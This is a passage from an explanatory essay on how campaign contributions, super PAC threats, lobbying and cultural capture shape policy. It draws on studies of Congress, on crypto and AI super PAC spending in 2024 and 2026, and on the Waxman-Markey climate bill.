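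The experiment provides almost no evidence about whether the attention changed what members of Congress did. Only nine cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and the House never voted on it. The word "donors" may also have led offices to think the organization cared unusually strongly about the chemical. But an organization without donors among its members could not send that signal, so it would be at a disadvantage either way.

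Local government may work differently. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public-records requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors had better access (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). But officials are legally required to answer records requests, while members of Congress can choose whom, if anyone, to meet, which leaves much more room for favouritism.

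### What a friend in office is worth

Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch used share prices to look for benefits from campaign contributions. If a company gains from having a politician it supported in office, investors should value the company more when that politician wins. Simply comparing companies that backed winners with companies that backed losers would mislead, because large and successful companies are better at backing winners. The researchers therefore used a regression discontinuity design, comparing companies whose candidates barely won with companies whose candidates barely lost, on the assumption that chance largely decided those elections.

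*When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (Kellogg Insight, 2017) describes a study of nearly 150,000 corporate PAC contributions in 18,744 congressional, state legislative and governors' races from 1980 to 2010. A narrow win for a company's candidate raised the company's share price by an average of 0.05 percent relative to a narrow loss, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

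Studying only close races leaves out some of the politicians a company would most like to know, such as the chair of the House's tax-writing committee, who is almost certain to be re-elected. As a check, the researchers used betting odds from 119 Senate races between 2004 and 2010 to test whether companies' shares rose when the candidates they backed became more likely to win. They again found no significant relationship.

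In a summary for the Cato Institute, the three researchers wrote that they could rule out that one more friendly politician raises a company's value by more than 0.3 percent on average. That limit is small for a large company, but a benefit below it could still be a very good return on a small gift. The median company in the earlier version of the study was worth about $1 billion and gave $3,750 in an election cycle. A benefit of 0.3 percent would be $3 million, or 800 times what the company gave.

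Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, used much the same design and got a very different result. He studied the 13 special elections (held to fill seats vacated between regular elections) from 1998 to 2010 that were decided by five points or less. Among the 97 companies that had contributed, those that backed only the winner outperformed those that backed only the loser by 1.7 to 6.8 percent of company value over the following days. Most of the gap came from falls in the value of companies that had backed losers.

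Noise probably doesn't explain the difference. Investors' reactions to any one race are harder to see in a general election, which settles hundreds of races at once, than in a special election, which is usually the only one that day. But noise should make an estimate less certain rather than push it toward zero, and Fowler and his colleagues had enough data to rule out average effects as large as Akey's.

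Akey's small sample is a better reason for doubt. Ninety-seven companies reacting to 13 elections provide much less independent evidence than 97 separate experiments would, and small studies that find an effect often exaggerate it. But the result held when he left out the most influential elections, and he found no such gap in special elections that were not close.

Akey thought his figures were too large for contributions of a few thousand dollars to explain. He treated a contribution as a visible sign of a broader relationship. The companies in his sample spent an average of $19 on lobbying for every dollar they gave to members of Congress, and a third of them employed at least one former government official. One of his examples is John Thune, who lobbied for a railroad before winning a Senate seat in 2004 with 50.6 percent of the vote. The railroad contributed to his campaign. In his first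 year, Thune added a provision to a transport bill that let the railroad apply for nearly $2.5 billion in federal funding, though the government rejected the application. Thune's two years on the railroad's payroll are a more plausible explanation for the provision than the contribution is.

If valuable relationships of this kind are rare, they could be worth a lot in Akey's 13 elections but disappear in an average over thousands of races, many of them for state legislatures. That may explain part of the difference between the studies, but not all of it, because Fowler and his colleagues also found no effect when they looked only at Senate races or only at races for governor. The larger study is the better guide to what a typical contribution brings.

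Neither study measures the combined value of an industry's allies. If an industry needs one committee chair to stop a bill and already has three reliable allies in the right places, a fourth adds nothing, even though the first three may be worth billions. A share-price study of one more ally's value would correctly find no effect, but it would be little help in estimating how much the industry's contributions had achieved in total.

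Removing contributions altogether would be a better test, and some states have come close to doing that. *Do campaign contributions buy favorable policies?* (Fouirnaies and Fowler, 2021) examines insurers, which are among the biggest donors in state politics. It compares the industry's outcomes within each state as campaign finance laws changed. Some of those changes sharply restricted corporate giving. If contributions had been buying favourable policy, insurers should have done worse once they could no longer give freely. The study found little evidence of this across several outcomes and kinds of reform.

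Insurers could still lobby after contributions were restricted, and may have done so more. The study is therefore better evidence about contributions than about industry influence as a whole. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that contributions are what keep regulation weak.

### Threats that cost nothing to make

All these studies examine money that donors gave. An industry may also influence a lawmaker with money it never spends, by convincing her that it will fund a campaign against her if she supports a bill.

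Suppose supporting the bill would raise a lawmaker's chance of re-election by 1 percentage point, and $10 million of hostile advertising would lower it by 10 points. If she thinks the chance of such an attack is greater than one in ten, she does better by dropping the bill.

A super PAC with $50 million can afford only five of these attacks, but it can frighten many more lawmakers than that. If 20 lawmakers are considering the bill and the super PAC would pick its five targets at random, each faces one chance in four of an attack and an expected loss of 2.5 points. All 20 back away without the super PAC spending anything. More than 50 lawmakers could defy the threat by supporting the bill together, because each would then have less than one chance in ten of being a target. But they would face the free-rider problem that Olson described, since each would rather somebody else went first even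 though they would be safe as a group.

Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, modeled interest groups that threaten to fund a candidate's opponent, and offered the model as a solution to Tullock's puzzle. In their example, a group gives a candidate $2,000 and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 unless she supports its policy. She has as much reason to cooperate as if the group had offered her $12,000, but the public record shows only the $2,000. Contributions could therefore be small because most of the influence comes from threatened donations that the group never has to make.

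The model predicts that groups with a narrow interest will give to only one candidate in a race and favour candidates who are likely to win easily. Chamon and Kaplan found both patterns in House elections from 1984 to 1990. PACs that gave to both parties hardly ever gave to both candidates in the same race. This is some evidence for the model, but a company that only wanted meetings would also give to likely winners, since access to a loser is of no use.

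Those elections came long before super PACs, when the most a PAC could threaten to give an opponent was $10,000. Chamon and Kaplan's model implies that tighter limits on contributions always weaken an interest group's influence, because they reduce the amount it can threaten to give. By the same reasoning, super PACs should have made threats far more powerful, since they can spend without limit.

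Successful threats to fund a challenger leave very little evidence. Bombardini and Trebbi note that their totals omit these threats, because a corporation that makes a credible one may never have to spend the money. Researchers can see the threats that failed and the money spent to make future threats believable.

### Fairshake and Sherrod Brown

The crypto industry has tried this strategy more openly than most. Its main super PAC network, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) describes the strategy as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and giving generously to actual or potential allies in both parties.

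Fairshake's best-known target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was sceptical of crypto. When he lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". But Donald Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points on the same day and Brown lost by less than four, so Brown might well have lost without any crypto money.

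What other lawmakers believed about Fairshake's role in Brown's defeat may have mattered more than its actual role. The following year, Congress passed the stablecoin law that the industry wanted. Members knew what had happened to Brown when they voted, but they also had other reasons to support the law, and it is impossible to tell from their votes which reason was decisive.

Brown ran again in 2026, in a special election for the Ohio seat that JD Vance had vacated. The crypto industry spent about $64 million to keep him out, and he won. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls the race the most expensive loss of the election for the crypto and AI super PACs. Brown's win shows that a lawmaker can survive an attack of this size, which should make the next threat less frightening. It does not prove that the advertising had no effect, since the ads could have taken several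 points off his margin without defeating him. This time he was also running in a midterm under a Republican president, and the president's party usually does badly in midterms.

A Fairshake spokesman told a crypto newsletter that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. Molly White, a writer who tracks the industry's political spending and is critical of it, grouped the races by how close they were. Her totals differ slightly from Fairshake's.

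| Type of race | Fairshake's record in 2026 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 of 74 | 100 percent |
| Competitive | 10 of 18 | 56 percent |

About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent went to the losing side. It did better in primaries, where fewer people vote and party labels don't help them choose. Crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million backed winners. But they also lost some expensive primaries, including a $10.3 million effort to stop Juliana Stratton from becoming the Democratic candidate for senator in Illinois. Fairshake lost three of the four competitive general elections. It won in Nebraska, where it spent almost $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent challenging a Republican member of the Senate Banking Committee.

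### The AI networks in 2026

AI companies and investors set up similar but opposing networks for the 2026 elections. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and federal preemption, in which national AI rules would override state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports the industry's argument that 50 different sets of state rules would slow development and give China an advantage. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors.

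The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and the company gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that none of it went to elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

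More than a quarter of that money went toward supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law regulating AI developers, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, using federal records, puts the combined figure lower, at $21.3 million, or 42 percent of what the two networks spent on primaries.

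Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future may have stopped Bores without gaining a vote in Congress. Its spending also may not have caused his defeat, because nearly twice as much AI money supported him as opposed him.

A state legislator considering an AI bill could draw opposite lessons from this. Bores's law brought him $8.1 million of hostile spending, and he lost, but it also brought him $15 million of support that he probably would not have had otherwise. In the earlier example, the super PAC could frighten 20 lawmakers because nobody had promised to defend them. A rival network that reliably protects its allies can weaken that threat, as Becker's theory of competing pressure groups would predict. But the public still depends on a few wealthy donors whose interests happen to overlap with its own.

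The AI networks became more cautious after the primaries. Shortly before the general election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

Its largest spending on a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that on the same day voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. If opponents can use the industry's support against a candidate, the networks have to worry that their spending will hurt the candidates they back, as well as that it will fail to hurt the ones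 they oppose.

### Why win rates say so little

A super PAC can largely set its win rate by choosing which races to spend on. Most seats in Congress are safe, so a group that spends a little on each of 90 safe incumbents will be on the winning side in nearly all 90 races without changing the outcome of any. A win rate also counts a small amount spent on a sure winner the same as the $64 million spent against Brown. *Election results*, White's database of crypto and AI election spending, lists 88 seats where such groups had spent money in the primaries. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of those seats, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of the $133.8 million supported the winning side.

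To measure persuasion, a researcher would need to know how each race would have gone without the money, and a win rate doesn't show that. Competitive races are more informative because the money could have mattered there, but super PACs choose which ones to enter. Ten wins in 18 could mean that the spending did nothing, or that several of the winners would have lost without it.

Win rates are even less useful for measuring deterrence. When a threat works, the lawmaker changes her position and the super PAC leaves her alone or perhaps supports her. If it spends a little to support her in a safe race, that race counts as another win. When a threat fails, the super PAC has to attack her, and the race counts as a win or a loss. A super PAC could therefore lose every competitive race whether it had silenced a hundred other lawmakers or none.

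Each side has interpreted the 2026 results in its own favour. Fairshake cites its 92 percent. It also cited a claimed 91 percent after the 2024 elections, saying that "the voters last year were clear". Public First called the general election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future could answer that Bores will not be in Congress, and that most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, including Public First's own. White argues that crypto's power in Congress rests largely on lawmakers' fear of its super PACs, and that this fear should now fade. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

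White is probably right about the direction. Part of what Fairshake gained in 2024 was a reputation, and Brown's return damages it, though perhaps only to a limited extent. Brown won in Ohio, but his race also showed other senators that opposing the crypto industry can draw $64 million in spending against them. Many would rather not take that risk, since they may be less resilient than Brown.

A super PAC cannot threaten retiring members of Congress with defeat, so comparing them with members who are running again would help test whether such threats hold back technology bills. If they do, retiring members should become more willing to support those bills than colleagues from the same party and similar districts who are seeking reelection. The difference should be greatest in close seats and should have grown after November 2024. A retiring member may still want a job in the industry, which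 would hide some of the effect.

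## What lobbyists supply: labour, information and contacts

Companies that contribute to campaigns often spend far more on lobbying than on contributions, as those in Akey's study did. Most of the lobbying money pays for people's time, and researchers disagree about what those people do that could affect whether a bill passes.

### Trading, persuading or helping

One account treats lobbying as an exchange of campaign money or other favours for lawmakers' votes. No court would enforce such a deal, and a lawmaker could take the contribution and vote as she liked, so the two sides would have to rely on trust built up over many deals. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, add that lawmakers readily meet think tanks and public interest groups, few of which have a PAC or anything else to trade. The exchange account still dominates research on trade policy, although Serlin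 and You (2026) note that it fits poorly with a large body of evidence on how lobbyists work.

Another theory is that lobbyists persuade lawmakers by telling them things they don't know, such as what a bill would do to an industry or how voters back home would react to it. Lobbyists also have a reason to mislead, so lawmakers have to judge whom to believe. If persuasion were the main purpose of lobbying, lobbyists would concentrate on undecided lawmakers. But researchers have found since the 1960s that lobbyists spend most of their effort on lawmakers who already agree with them, much less on the undecided, and very little on opponents.

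Hall and Deardorff see this as a sign of lobbyists' influence, whereas the political scientists who first noticed it thought it meant that lobbyists had little. Hall and Deardorff argue that most lobbying is a legislative subsidy, which is free labour, information and political intelligence for lawmakers who share the lobbyist's goal. A lobbyist might draft an amendment, summarise a long technical report on one page, or find out which colleagues are wavering. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) quotes a news report that lobbyists for the biotechnology company Genentech wrote all or part of the statements that more than a dozen lawmakers made in the 2009 House debate on health care.

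### How help shifts effort without changing opinions

Hall and Deardorff's model begins with the work lawmakers must do to influence a bill. Lawmakers have limited staff time and care about many issues, while a lobbyist specialises in a few and can reduce the effort needed to work on one of them.

Suppose a lawmaker has 100 hours of staff time a month to divide between a privacy bill and other issues, and each hour produces one unit of progress. Let A be her progress on the bill and O her progress on other issues. If she wants to maximize √A + 2√O, she does best by giving the bill 20 hours and other issues 80.

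Now a lobbyist offers an hour of useful work for every hour the legislator's staff spend on the bill, so each staff hour produces two units of progress on it. The legislator's best choice is to give the bill about 33 staff hours. Progress on the bill rises from 20 to 67 and progress on everything else falls from 80 to 67, even though she cares about privacy exactly as much as before.

Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant, where the recipient has to contribute something to get the money. A lobbyist who hands over 20 hours of finished work achieves far less. The office then has the equivalent of 120 hours and divides them in the old proportions, with 24 for the bill and 96 for everything else. Its staff do only four hours of their own work on the bill and spend the time saved on other things.

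The model also explains why lobbyists choose allies, especially strong ones. The strong supporter in the table has the opposite priorities and wants to maximise 2√A + √O.

| Progress on the bill | No help | 20 free hours | Matching help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild supporter | 20 | 24 | 67 |
| Strong supporter | 80 | 96 | 178 |

A lawmaker who opposes a lobbyist's goal has no use for the lobbyist's help, and an undecided one may waste it. The exact numbers depend on how willing a lawmaker is to neglect one issue for another. A lawmaker less willing to do so might keep her staff on the bill for the same 20 hours and get twice as much work from those hours.

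Some allies can also achieve more in the same amount of time. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to favour committee leaders, who have expert staff and influence over the agenda, and party leaders, who can easily speed up, delay or kill a bill. A lawmaker who opposes a bill makes progress by delaying it. An industry that wants no new law can therefore look for a committee chair who already has doubts and supply awkward questions for a hearing, a list of drafting errors, or a rival bill.

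This makes it harder to separate industry pressure from real disagreement. The chair's doubts may be sincere, and he may have had them before he met the lobbyist, but without the industry's help he might have spent his time on something else. As Hall and Deardorff put it, "Representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised." Consumer groups can subsidise their own allies in the same way, but they can rarely afford to do as much.

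The subsidy account allows for some persuasion and exchange. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change a lawmaker's position if her views are weak, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. News coverage focuses on these fights, but most bills never reach a public vote.

### Influence in committee

If lobbying mainly changes how hard lawmakers work, its effects should show up more clearly in committees than in floor votes. *Buying Time* (Hall and Wayman, 1990) used staff interviews and the records of drafting sessions to measure how actively members of three House committees worked on three bills. Members who were likely to agree with the donor groups were more active when those groups had given them more money.

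Hall and Wayman's explanation was that contributions buy a friendly lawmaker's time, but Hall later came to doubt this. He and Deardorff point out that the median PAC contribution was well under $1,000, and a lawmaker who receives thousands of contributions can't give much time in return for each. They suspect that the lobbyists' help accounted for most of the effect Hall and Wayman found, and that the money mainly gained access or signalled a shared goal. That would fit Kalla and Broockman's experiment, in which offices gave donors meetings with more senior people.

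Three bills are a small sample, and groups have a reason to give more to members they expect to be active anyway. Still, the study offers an explanation for the weak link between contributions and roll-call votes. If two members vote for an amendment, the roll call shows the same vote for both, even if one spent a month negotiating it and the other read about it that morning.

### What a former aide loses when the senator leaves

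The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and jobs in the industries that government regulates. From 1998 to 2008, people with federal government experience made up about 42 percent of the lobbyists at lobbying firms but brought in 56 percent of the revenue. They might bring in more revenue because they know powerful people, understand how Congress works, or are unusually able.

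*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) isolates the value of a lobbyist's contacts. When a senator retires or loses an election, a lobbyist who used to work for that senator keeps her ability and her knowledge of procedure, but her former boss no longer has a vote. The paper compares each former aide's revenue before and after such a departure, using as a benchmark lobbyists whose former bosses belonged to the same party and chamber and stayed in office.

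Former Senate aides who became lobbyists brought in 24 percent less revenue after the senator they had worked for left office, a loss of about $182,000 a year for the median former aide. This figure includes the full value of every contract they worked on, even those shared with colleagues, so their own pay probably fell by less. Their revenue had been steady before the senator left, dropped within six months, and was still about 20 percent lower three years later.

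The loss depended on how much power the politician had held. Former aides' revenue fell by 36 percent if the departing senator had sat on the Finance Committee, which writes tax law, and by 31 percent for the Appropriations Committee, which controls spending. In the House, it fell by 35 percent when a member of the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee left. The researchers found no significant loss when the departing politician had sat on none of the main tax and spending committees.

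This is strong evidence that clients pay for access to particular people. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues think it counts against theories in which lobbyists supply only expertise. It is weaker evidence against the subsidy account than it seems, because the subsidy includes political intelligence. A former aide may know which argument will worry the senator and which staff member writes the amendments, and that knowledge also becomes useless when the senator leaves.

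Revenue shows only what clients are willing to pay. The study has no direct evidence that clients got better legislation for their money, and they could be overpaying lobbyists who exaggerate their influence. But many clients are large companies that buy these services year after year, so it would be surprising if they got nothing in return.

### Expertise and contacts

Bertrand and colleagues studied about 37,000 lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. They treated a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had personally contributed to that politician's campaign. This measure picks up only about 40 percent of the links between former aides and their old bosses.

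When a lawmaker moved to a committee that covered a different subject, lobbyists connected to that lawmaker often switched to the new subject too. They were between 17 and 77 percent more likely than average to work on the lawmaker's new issues, depending on the method of comparison. This pattern appeared only when lobbyist and lawmaker belonged to the same party. It suggests that lobbyists do not mainly sell expertise, since a health care specialist who did would keep working on health care when a friendly lawmaker moved from a health committee to a defence committee.

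But lawmakers also seem to want expert advice. Among a politician's connected lobbyists, about 26 percent of the specialists came from the opposing party, compared with about 17 percent of the non-specialists. Lawmakers would have little reason to turn to experts from the other party if they wanted only favours or friendly company, but those experts could help them check whether their own side's lobbyists were exaggerating.

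Clients paid a larger premium for contacts than for expertise. A lobbying contract cost about 8 to 10 percent more if the team included someone connected to a politician who handled the issue, and 3 to 5 percent more if it included a relevant specialist. Specialists did not earn more when Congress became busy with their subject. The extra work mostly went to non-specialists who moved into the field, which suggests that clients could find or develop enough expertise but could not easily create new political contacts.

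Contacts may help information reach lawmakers. In 2006 John Boehner, then a leading House Republican, argued that lawmakers can't tell honest lobbyists from dishonest ones without long-standing personal relationships. A company with a good argument about a bill may still need someone the lawmaker trusts to present it. That is a reasonable defence of paying for contacts, although a group with an equally good argument but no former Senate aide is at a disadvantage.

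The revolving door could also improve government, because the prospect of a lucrative career afterwards may attract able people to modestly paid congressional staff jobs. But Blanes i Vidal and colleagues point out that contacts can lose their value. An aide who has become close to a powerful senator has good reason to leave while that senator is still in office. Congress may therefore lose talented people just as they become most useful, leaving less experienced offices that need more help from lobbyists.

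Cooling-off periods, which bar people from lobbying for a time after they leave government, could make lobbying less attractive to former aides because their contacts may lose their value during the wait. For the same reason, cooling-off periods could also discourage some able people from taking government jobs.

Technology companies buy from the same market, and a headcount like Issue One's is a poor guide to what they get. One lobbyist who used to run a committee chair's office could be worth more than twenty without contacts. Official filings are an incomplete guide too, since GAO found that some may omit lobbyists' past government jobs.

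Bertrand and colleagues noticed that large lobbying firms employed few people with technical training, even when they lobbied on biotechnology or nuclear energy. AI lobbying has grown quickly, and if it follows the pattern they found, much of the new work will go to well-connected generalists. AI companies can supply the engineering knowledge themselves and hire outside lobbyists to get it to the right office.

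### Why a tiny effect can be worth paying for

A lobbyist's price is weak evidence of whether lobbying changes laws. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2015) tried to measure this effect directly for every energy policy in the bills of the 2007–2008 Congress, excluding spending bills.

Kang tracked individual provisions because they can become law even when the bills that first contained them fail. A bill to promote domestic energy production failed in that Congress, but its extension of a solar tax credit was enacted as part of the rescue of the financial industry. A researcher who looked only at the energy bill would have counted the solar companies' lobbying as a failure. Kang used a computer to compare the wording of bill sections, grouped the matching ones, and combined different proposals on the same issue if they affected the industry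 in the same direction. This gave her 538 policies in 445 bills. Congress enacted 45 of the policies, and 387 never got out of committee.

Lobbying reports give an organisation's total spending but not how much it spent on each provision. Kang therefore built a model of four competing coalitions, representing coal, oil and gas, nuclear power, and renewable energy. In the model, each coalition spends on a policy until another dollar of lobbying would bring only a dollar of expected benefit.

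Her model implies that lobbying changed the average policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points, and that the largest effect on any policy was about 0.4 points. When both sides lobbied, about a fifth of their efforts cancelled out.

Even a small change in a policy's chances can be worth paying for. In the model, the average energy policy was worth about $800 million to the coal coalition, so a change of 0.05 percentage points in its chances would be worth about $400,000. The coalition spent an average of about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied. Across the four coalitions, Kang estimated average returns of 137 to 152 percent.

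The returns are less certain than the small effect on legislation, because Kang could not observe what most policies were worth to each coalition. She inferred their value partly from the coalitions' decisions to lobby, and she assumed that they lobby only when they expect to gain, so a positive return is close to being an assumption. The 27 policies with a stated budget, most of which supported renewable energy, give her estimates some support. Congress authorised an average of $736 million for them, which is close to her estimate of $770 million for the value of a policy aimed at renewables.

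Kang also found that lobbying against a policy was more effective than lobbying for it. In the most favourable case for each side, $3 million spent by opponents lowered a policy's chances by 1.2 percentage points, while the same amount spent by supporters raised them by 0.05. However, the estimate for opponents is imprecise, and the difference disappears under another plausible version of the model.

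Like any study of introduced bills, Kang's misses policies that lobbyists kept from being proposed. For this reason, Kang explains in a summary of her work, it would be a mistake to conclude that Congress would have passed much the same laws without lobbyists. Most of the policies she studied were also unlikely to pass from the start, so opponents had little to do. An average over hundreds of such policies could hide a large effect on the few that came close to passing.

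### The Waxman-Markey climate bill

The American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called the Waxman-Markey bill after its sponsors, came close to becoming law. It would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade emission permits, aiming to cut emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020. The House passed it in the summer of 2009, but its supporters gave up on passing it in the Senate a year later.

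Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, estimated how much lobbying had reduced the Waxman-Markey climate bill's chances of becoming law. They first needed to know which companies stood to gain or lose from the bill. Companies' own statements were unreliable, so Meng and Rode used investors' assessments instead.

While Congress was considering the bill, people bet on its passage in a prediction market. If a bet that pays $1 when the bill passes costs 40 cents, the implied chance of passage is roughly 40 percent. Suppose the price rises to 50 cents and an oil company's shares fall by 0.5 percent more than they otherwise would have. The 10-point rise in the bill's chances has cost the company 0.5 percent of its value, so certain passage would cost it about 5 percent. If the company is worth $20 billion, it has $1 billion at stake. In an earlier paper using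 this method, Meng estimated that the bill would have reduced the total value of listed American companies by $150 billion, or about 1 percent.

Meng and Rode then matched each company's expected gain or loss to its reported lobbying on the bill. Companies with more to gain or lose spent more. *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019) lists Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford among the expected losers, while General Electric was one of the biggest spenders among the expected winners. The bill attracted about 14 percent of all reported federal lobbying money at the time.

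Finally, Meng and Rode estimated what the lobbying had achieved, using a model of a contest in which companies spend money to raise or lower the bill's chances of passing. In this model, a company spends more for a given amount at stake if it expects its lobbying to work well, so spending patterns help show how effective the lobbying was. They concluded that companies that stood to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that stood to gain.

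Overall, they estimated that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 percent according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from the University of Chicago's energy institute. Earlier research had valued the climate damage the bill would have prevented at $467 billion, and 13 percent of that is about $60 billion.

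The method assumes that the betting price is a fair estimate of the bill's chances, which is doubtful if few people are trading. It also assumes that the news that changed those chances didn't affect the companies in some other way. If a worsening economy both hurt car makers and made senators less willing to pass the bill, Ford would appear to have less to lose from the bill than it did. The method leaves out private companies and environmental groups, which have no share price.

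The most important assumption is that spending indicates effectiveness. Companies facing losses may spend heavily because they are frightened, whether or not the lobbying works. Meng and Rode suggest that the losers may have been better at organising, gathering information or lobbying on related issues, but they could not tell from their data which explanation was right. They also studied a single bill, which could only pass or fail, so nobody can check the 13-point figure against the outcome.

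Even if the estimate is correct, lobbying accounts for less than a quarter of the risk that the bill would fail. That risk would have been 45 percent without lobbying, and lobbying raised it to 58 percent. The Democrats were only a handful of votes short. In emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy*, Meng lists other common explanations for the failure, including the loss of the Democrats' filibuster-proof majority after Senator Edward Kennedy died, President Obama's decision to put health care first, and the rise of the Tea Party.

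Meng and Rode's estimate of 13 points is 260 times Kang's average effect. Much of the gap comes from the choice of cases. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the Waxman-Markey bill, according to EPIC, while the coalitions in Kang's study typically spent a few hundred thousand dollars or less on each policy. But in Kang's model, even $350 million spent against a bill with a 55 percent chance of passing would lower that chance by only about 2.5 points. That calculation goes far beyond the spending she observed and may be badly wrong, but it suggests that the two models also differ in how much effect the same spending has.

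Meng and Rode used their model to study how a future climate bill could pass. Giving free emission permits to the companies with the most to lose would reduce their reason to fight the bill and improve its chances. The government would give up revenue from selling those permits, so the industry would still gain from its power to obstruct, and its influence would appear in the terms of a law that passed.

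## How industry shapes what lawmakers believe

The companies that fought the Waxman-Markey bill expected it to cost them money and paid lobbyists to stop it. An industry has much less to fight if lawmakers and regulators already believe that its interests are the same as the public's, and that belief can spread without anyone making a donation, a promise or a threat.

For two decades before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, American bank regulators gave banks most of what they wanted, and many of them seem to have sincerely believed that freer financial markets would benefit everyone. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014), the law professor James Kwak attributes this belief to cultural capture, in which officials absorb an industry's view of the world through unstated shared assumptions. He wrote about agencies, but noted that the same ideas could apply elsewhere in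 government.

### Identity, status and social networks

In 1992 a Californian named Barbara Smiley sued Citibank over the late fees on her credit card. During the case, the bank's main federal regulator proposed a rule that classified late fees as interest. Federal law let a bank follow its home state's rules on interest, so Citibank could follow the law of South Dakota, where it had put its credit card business, instead of California's limits. Twenty-five states sided with Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won.

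The bank had a respectable argument that sparing it from fifty sets of fee limits might make credit cheaper. Kwak thinks a regulator who sees herself as a steward of efficient markets will find such an argument more appealing than one who sees herself as a defender of ordinary people against large companies, even if both want the same thing for borrowers.

Shared identity also affects whom people trust. In one experiment, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. Kwak writes that staff from the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution in 2010, and an executive introduced himself to someone he thought was one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, explaining that they worked for a bank regulator.

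People also defer to those with prestige, even when it is irrelevant to the question. In another experiment, researchers called some players "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz, though they had chosen them more or less at random. Other players then offered the stars more money when dividing a sum. Before the crisis, bankers had wealth and glamour, and several Nobel Prize-winning economists supported their case for financial innovation. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics had good reason to weigh the economists' reputations, but she may also have enjoyed being on the fashionable side.

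Social networks have a more ordinary influence, because it is unpleasant to disappoint people you see often. After a friendly meeting with Treasury officials, the blogger Steve Randy Waldman felt more sympathetic to them and wrote, "I have been corrupted, a little." Industries can hold far more of these meetings than their critics can. In early 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the agency writing new rules for derivatives trading, said that it had held 475 meetings in five months and that probably more than 90 percent were with large institutions or corporations. Consumer groups had campaigned hard while Congress was debating the financial reform law, but they lacked the staff to keep visiting agencies month after month. Olson's argument about organising therefore applies to friendships as well as campaign funds.

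### Telling influence from honest agreement

Kwak has never claimed that he can prove cultural capture. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he "completely concede[s] the identification problem" because every regulatory decision has several possible causes and nobody collects data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. A regulator with many friends in banking may have adopted their views, or may have befriended them because he already shared those views.

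The laboratory experiments avoid this problem because researchers assign people to groups. They are good evidence that identity and status affect judgment in general, but not that either one changed a particular rule. Even the most suspicious real cases usually have another explanation. The Office of Thrift Supervision, for instance, let the lender IndyMac backdate new capital to make its finances look healthier. A sincere belief in free markets seems unlikely to explain that decision, but the office also depended on fees from the institutions it supervised, so self-interest explains it at least as well as culture does.

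Cultural capture also does not always favour business. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which tends to attract people who care about the environment and expect to stand up to polluters. If he is right, industries gain most from cultural capture when their critics rarely work in government and their subject is hard for outsiders to judge. AI is hard for outsiders to judge, but how often its critics work in government depends on whom Congress and the agencies hire.

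### How tobacco companies paid for doubt

An industry can influence beliefs more deliberately by paying for research. The tobacco industry's campaign is the best-documented example because lawsuits forced cigarette companies to release millions of pages of internal documents.

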